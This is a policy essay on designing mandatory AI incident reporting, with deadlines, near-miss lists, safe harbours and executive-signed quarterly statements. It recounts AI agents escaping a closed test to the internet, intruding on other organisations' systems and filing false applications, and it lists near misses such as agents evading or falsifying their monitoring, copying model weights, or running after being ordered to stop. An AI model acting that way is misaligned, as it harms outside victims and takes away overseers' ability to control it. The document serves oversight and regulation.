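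A limit of 24 hours from a reasonable suspicion seems right for reporting a theft of model weights, and it should cover attempts. eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, a rule for a uranium enrichment company, allows only one hour after discovery of a theft of nuclear material. But a plant can check for missing uranium by weighing it, while a developer may need most of a day to tell a theft from an engineer's large backup. California currently requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the EU's Code of Practice allows five days.

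When an agent has broken into somebody else's system, the victim needs to know first, because only the victim can fix the vulnerability. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the federal guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists coordinating with affected parties before notifying the government, and informing the public last. A rule could follow that order by setting deadlines of 24 hours to notify the victim and 72 hours to notify the regulator, counted from when staff have records showing what the agent did.

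Immediate notice could be required when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, damages it, or submits false information to it. This trigger covers all five known episodes from May to August 2026. It applies regardless of the agent's reasons, so Google couldn't have avoided a report by arguing that the model had behaved as intended. Treating a series of related actions as one incident, as the SEC does for cyberattacks, would limit the number of reports and prevent a developer from dismissing 20 false visa applications one at a time.

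### Near misses

The sharpest disagreement is over agents that exceed their limits but harm nobody. The federal guidance defines "near miss" more narrowly than most writers do. If an agent significantly exceeds its limits, the guidance counts that as a control incident, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. When OpenAI's agents escaped to the internet in May, it was therefore a control incident under the guidance, although it was a near miss in the ordinary sense.

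Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A regulator that receives reports only of harmful events therefore has very few cases to learn from. Hoefer adds that a collection of reports can show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events seldom lead to harm.

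GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

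The main opposing case comes from *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Forum would require reports only for events that meet concrete thresholds or harm categories and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that a broad duty could discourage companies from sharing early warnings with one another, because taking part in a sharing scheme could itself trigger a legal duty.

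The Forum published its brief two weeks before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. By then, its members had had a voluntary agreement for over a year to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, such as autonomy. An escape through a flaw in the developer's own network fits only the last category, if any. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no figures. No public information shows whether OpenAI told the other members about the escape.

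Evidence from other industries is mixed. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected over two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes reporters' names. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports to punish anyone. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

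AI looks more like rail than aviation in this respect. Wei and Heim expect that AI developers may also be hard to persuade, because they compete closely and are reluctant to share technical details. Aviation's reporters are also mostly individuals, such as pilots, who benefit personally from the protection. There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so the record would have a large gap if even two did not take part.

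A mandatory but non-punitive duty would fit better. Most near misses could go into a monthly list, and a short set of named events would need notice within 72 hours:

- an agent reaches the internet or another organisation's systems from an environment meant to prevent it
- an agent disables, evades or falsifies its own monitoring
- an agent copies model weights, or tries to
- an agent keeps running after staff have ordered it to stop.

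The reports could go to NIST, which, like NASA, doesn't regulate the companies concerned. The federal guidance has already set up channels for sharing near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA, but using them is voluntary.

### New capabilities, training runs and internal use

Suppose a test shows that a developer's new internal model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Outsiders can't use the model yet, so harm would first require a release, a theft or a malicious employee. The government would therefore have some weeks to check the result and ask how the developer protects the model. Notice within 14 days, and in any case before release or wider internal use, should be fast enough. If a test instead finds a flaw in software that hospitals already use, the developer should tell the software's maker at once.

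A dangerous test result is a weaker trigger than the others because the developer chooses the tests and usually decides which results count as dangerous. The developer could even avoid the duty to report by not testing. Requiring set tests at set intervals can fix part of the problem, so that there are always results to check against the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum treats dangerous capabilities as a subject for voluntary sharing and describes developers informally briefing agencies on their findings. That can work while relations are good, but a developer with an awkward result just before a launch has a strong reason to delay the briefing.

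*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) sets out an earlier plan for giving safety information to governments and other developers, with one route built on companies' own commitments and another on regulation. Under the first, developers would pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would give companies a reason to report even when no law required it, though a rich developer might prefer to lose the money.

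Nothing dangerous happens on the first day of a training run, so the government only needs enough warning to prepare its testers. A quarterly list of planned runs would provide that, as long as developers also had to give notice before starting any run not on the latest list. This extra notice would cover runs approved too late for the list, which the 2024 US proposal could miss.

First internal use is more urgent. Once staff give a model real work and access to real systems, it can do damage there or escape. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was one that OpenAI never released. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle doubts like those over the EU's research exemption. A notice of first use would come before any incident and would begin a waiting period like Amodei's.

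The developer should send this notice no later than the day it first uses the model for anything except testing. Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased internal models from four months of 2026, a rate of about nine a year. If six developers matched that rate, the regulator would receive about one notice a week. As with Amodei's wait, the regulator should compare each model with the last one reported, so that it counts small upgrades cumulatively.

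### Changes with no date

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, Singer and colleagues warn that the state will need to respond to the challenges of possible recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. A government would badly want to know that this was happening, but it doesn't begin on a particular day, because a developer's researchers hand over a little more work to AI each month.

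Regular reports suit measures such as the share of research computing that AI agents direct without a person approving each job, but quarterly reports could miss a rapid rise. If that share doubled every month from 12%, it would reach 96% in three months, so a developer could go from mostly human to almost wholly automated research between two reports. A rule could therefore require quarterly figures at first and monthly ones once the share passes a set level, such as 25%. In this example, the developer would pass 25% early in the second month, and the regulator would receive a figure of about 48% at the end of that month.

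The same rule is hard to evade, because nobody has to decide whether a change is significant. But developers would choose what to count as approval, and a manager who clicks "accept" on 200 jobs a day directs little of that work. The regulator would need a common definition of approval and the right to inspect the logs.

Monitoring coverage, the share of agents' actions that a developer's monitors check, can also decline slowly. If it falls steadily from 98% to 80% over a year, it drops only 1.5 points a month, but the unmonitored share grows tenfold. Quarterly reporting is fast enough for this. The figure also helps the regulator interpret a lack of incident reports, which is much more reassuring from a developer that monitors 98% of its agents' actions than from one that monitors 80%.

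### Misuse by customers

A developer may see a customer using its model to plan a shooting or break into a hospital's network. If an attack is under way or somebody's life is in danger, the developer should contact the police or CISA within 24 hours, and sooner if it can. Most misuse is less urgent, and a large developer may block thousands of suspicious requests a day. Reporting each one would make the urgent reports harder to find and give the government records on many people who had only asked an odd question. Quarterly totals by type of misuse would show the trend without naming anyone.

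Developers often won't be the first to hear about harm involving their models. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. People harmed through an AI application will probably complain to the company that runs it, which may have bought the model from another company. The law should require the company running the application to pass serious complaints on to the developer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as a matter that still needs work.

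Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object more broadly to duties that cover only frontier developers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that could adapt its strategy as it went. The model's publisher would have no logs of such an attack. Victims would have to report it under rules like the one for infrastructure operators, so the frontier laws can't replace those rules.

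### Objections and replies

The Frontier Model Forum's main worry about broad duties is that too many reports would hide the important ones. The number of staff needed to review them depends mostly on the length of each report. If ten developers each had one harmful incident a year, with 300 near misses per incident (the highest estimate), the regulator would receive 3,000 near-miss reports a year. At two hours per report, reviewing them would take between three and four full-time staff. At a full day per report, it would take about 14, more than a third of the EU's unit.

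Short forms and monthly lists therefore solve much of the problem, and a regulator can shorten the list of triggers later, as the nuclear regulator did. The hospital ratio may also be too high or too low for AI. The Forum's second objection is harder to answer: vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so nobody can compare the results. Naming the events, as in the list of near misses above, solves part of this problem, but somebody will have to update the list as agents misbehave in new ways.

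The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports, but its argument applies only to deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause or assessed the full impact. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, with a notice shortly after discovery and details later. The first notice need only cover basics such as the model, the victim and a person to call. The developer should be able to correct honest mistakes without a penalty, since some are bound to occur. For example, OpenAI's email to Services Australia was wrong about credentials even after 29 days.

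The recipient also has to be ready. The Forum is right that a duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond, and the Medicare email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Nuclear operators phone an operations centre that the regulator keeps staffed. Companies can report oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies to the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which forwards each report to the right agency. US cybersecurity reporting, by contrast, was split among 22 federal agencies with at least 45 separate requirements, some of them duplicates. A single number for AI incidents would cost little and save developers from working out which of several offices to call.

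### Legal exposure and safe harbours

Companies' fear of liability is the most serious objection, because it can discourage them from looking for incidents as well as reporting them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Firms that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which makes later reports less useful. Criminal liability is a smaller worry because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself.

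A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company won't face certain consequences if it reports on time. Kolt and colleagues recommend one to protect developers from liability arising from their reports, and GovAI suggests piloting one. According to Emergent, the White House task force also wants federal agencies to limit liability.

A hypothetical calculation shows why a safe harbour might be necessary. Suppose that reporting a near miss costs a developer $5 million in lawyers, delays and regulatory action. If the developer hides it, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, and the developer then pays the same $5 million plus a $1 million penalty. Hiding therefore costs $600,000 on average. Without a safe harbour, the penalty would have to be $45 million to make hiding cost as much as reporting. If a safe harbour cut the cost of a prompt report to $500,000, the $1 million penalty would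 be enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding.

The numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on the low chance of discovery, which seems realistic for events on a company's own computers. A regulator could also raise that chance, for example by placing evaluators inside companies.

If a developer's agent destroys a small company's files, a safe harbour that grants the developer immunity for reporting the incident leaves the company to bear the loss. Near misses have no victims, so a generous safe harbour for them harms almost nobody. For harmful events, it should cover only the report itself, so that a victim can still sue over the damage but can't use the developer's notice as evidence. It should never cover a false or late report, or a repeat of a failure the developer had promised to fix.

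### Reports that would be dangerous if they leaked

Some reports could help an attacker. A notice about the Medicare breach would have described an open flaw in a government website, and a notice about a new model might explain how testers got it to help with a weapon. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses carries this risk, but that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning.

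Developers can keep most of the dangerous detail out of the first notice. A developer can tell an agency that a particular model now gives expert-level help with pathogens without sending the questions and answers, which officials who need them can read at the developer's office. Cybersecurity agencies already label documents by who may receive them. The October guidance is labeled for unrestricted sharing, while a report on stolen weights could carry the strictest label, which limits it to named people.

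California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. But secrecy can go too far, as when the FDA's hidden summaries kept surgeons from learning how often staplers failed. A regulator can avoid this by publishing the number and type of reports every quarter and withholding only the details that would help someone cause harm.

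### A signed statement that nothing happened

Event-triggered duties all depend on the developer noticing the event and deciding that it qualifies. A calendar-based report can provide a check on both. At the end of each quarter, a senior executive would sign either a list of every reportable event or a statement that there were none, much as US employers do for workplace injuries.

In the earlier example, a reportable event occurs in one quarter out of ten. If a firm finds and reports half of its events, a quarter with no report hides one about once in 19 times. If an executive must also sign a statement of no events, and the search before signing catches four out of five of the events the firm had missed, the statement would be wrong about once in 91 times. If the executive signs without any search, the figure stays at one in 19, so the form has to require the company to describe its search.

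For a developer, a useful statement would fit on about one page:

- how many agent runs there were, what share of them the company searched, and when it finished
- what share of agents' actions the monitors covered
- each event that staff considered reporting but decided not to, with a one-line reason
- the signature of an executive who is liable for a knowingly false statement.

The list of rejected events would probably be the most valuable part. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and a company's lawyers could have advised in good faith that the May escape didn't qualify either. With this form, the state would still have received a one-line report that agents had reached the internet from a closed test. A developer could leave that line out, but hiding an event from the regulator is much riskier than reading a definition narrowly.

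New York's new office could require the statement by rule, without a new law. In Illinois, outside auditors don't have to check incident reports, but their audits would probably cover a statement included in the quarterly summary.

Requiring an executive's signature doesn't improve a company's monitoring, and an executive can honestly certify that nothing happened in a quarter when the monitors missed something. Reports from outside the company can help reveal these events. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. If a hosting company or a police force reports an event in a quarter for which the developer certified that nothing happened, the regulator knows where to begin its inquiries.

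### The developments, sorted

The deadlines in the table are judgements based on the four tests, and a regulator should expect to change them after a few years of reports. They run from when there is reasonable belief that the event has happened, unless the table gives another starting point. The quarterly signed statement would cover every row of the table.

| Development | Deadline or cycle | Main reason | Who disagrees |
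|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | 24 hours from reasonable suspicion, including attempts | Nobody can recall the copy, and other developers may have the same weakness | California's legislators, who required a report only after death or injury; the drafters of the EU's Code, who allowed five days |
| Agent exceeds its limits and harms outsiders | 24 hours to the victim, 72 hours to the regulator | Only the victim can close the hole | Frontier Model Forum, if the first notice must contain an analysis |
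| Agent exceeds its limits without harm | 72 hours for named events, a monthly list for the rest | These events warn of worse ones but are numerous | Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary sharing |
| Test shows a dangerous new capability | 14 days from the test, and always before release or wider internal use | Harm usually needs access to the model, which takes time | Frontier Model Forum, which treats this as a subject for voluntary sharing |
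| Start of a large training run | Quarterly list of planned runs, plus notice before any unlisted run | Testers need time to prepare, but nothing dangerous happens on the first day | EU legislators, who require notice within two weeks; Omaar, who objects to computing thresholds |
| First internal use of a much stronger model | No later than the first day of use | The model can do damage, or help build its successor, from that day | California's legislators, who left internal use to three-monthly summaries |
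| AI takes over most of a developer's research | Quarterly figures, monthly above a set level | The change has no date but could outrun a quarterly report | Lifland, who wants caps on research computing as well as information |
| Serious misuse by customers | 24 hours if an attack is under way or life is in danger, quarterly totals otherwise | Individual reports on all misuse would bury the urgent ones | Matias and Zhang, who want reporting to extend beyond frontier developers |
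| Slow changes, such as falling monitoring coverage | Quarterly | No single month's change is an event | Little open dispute, though companies may resist publication |
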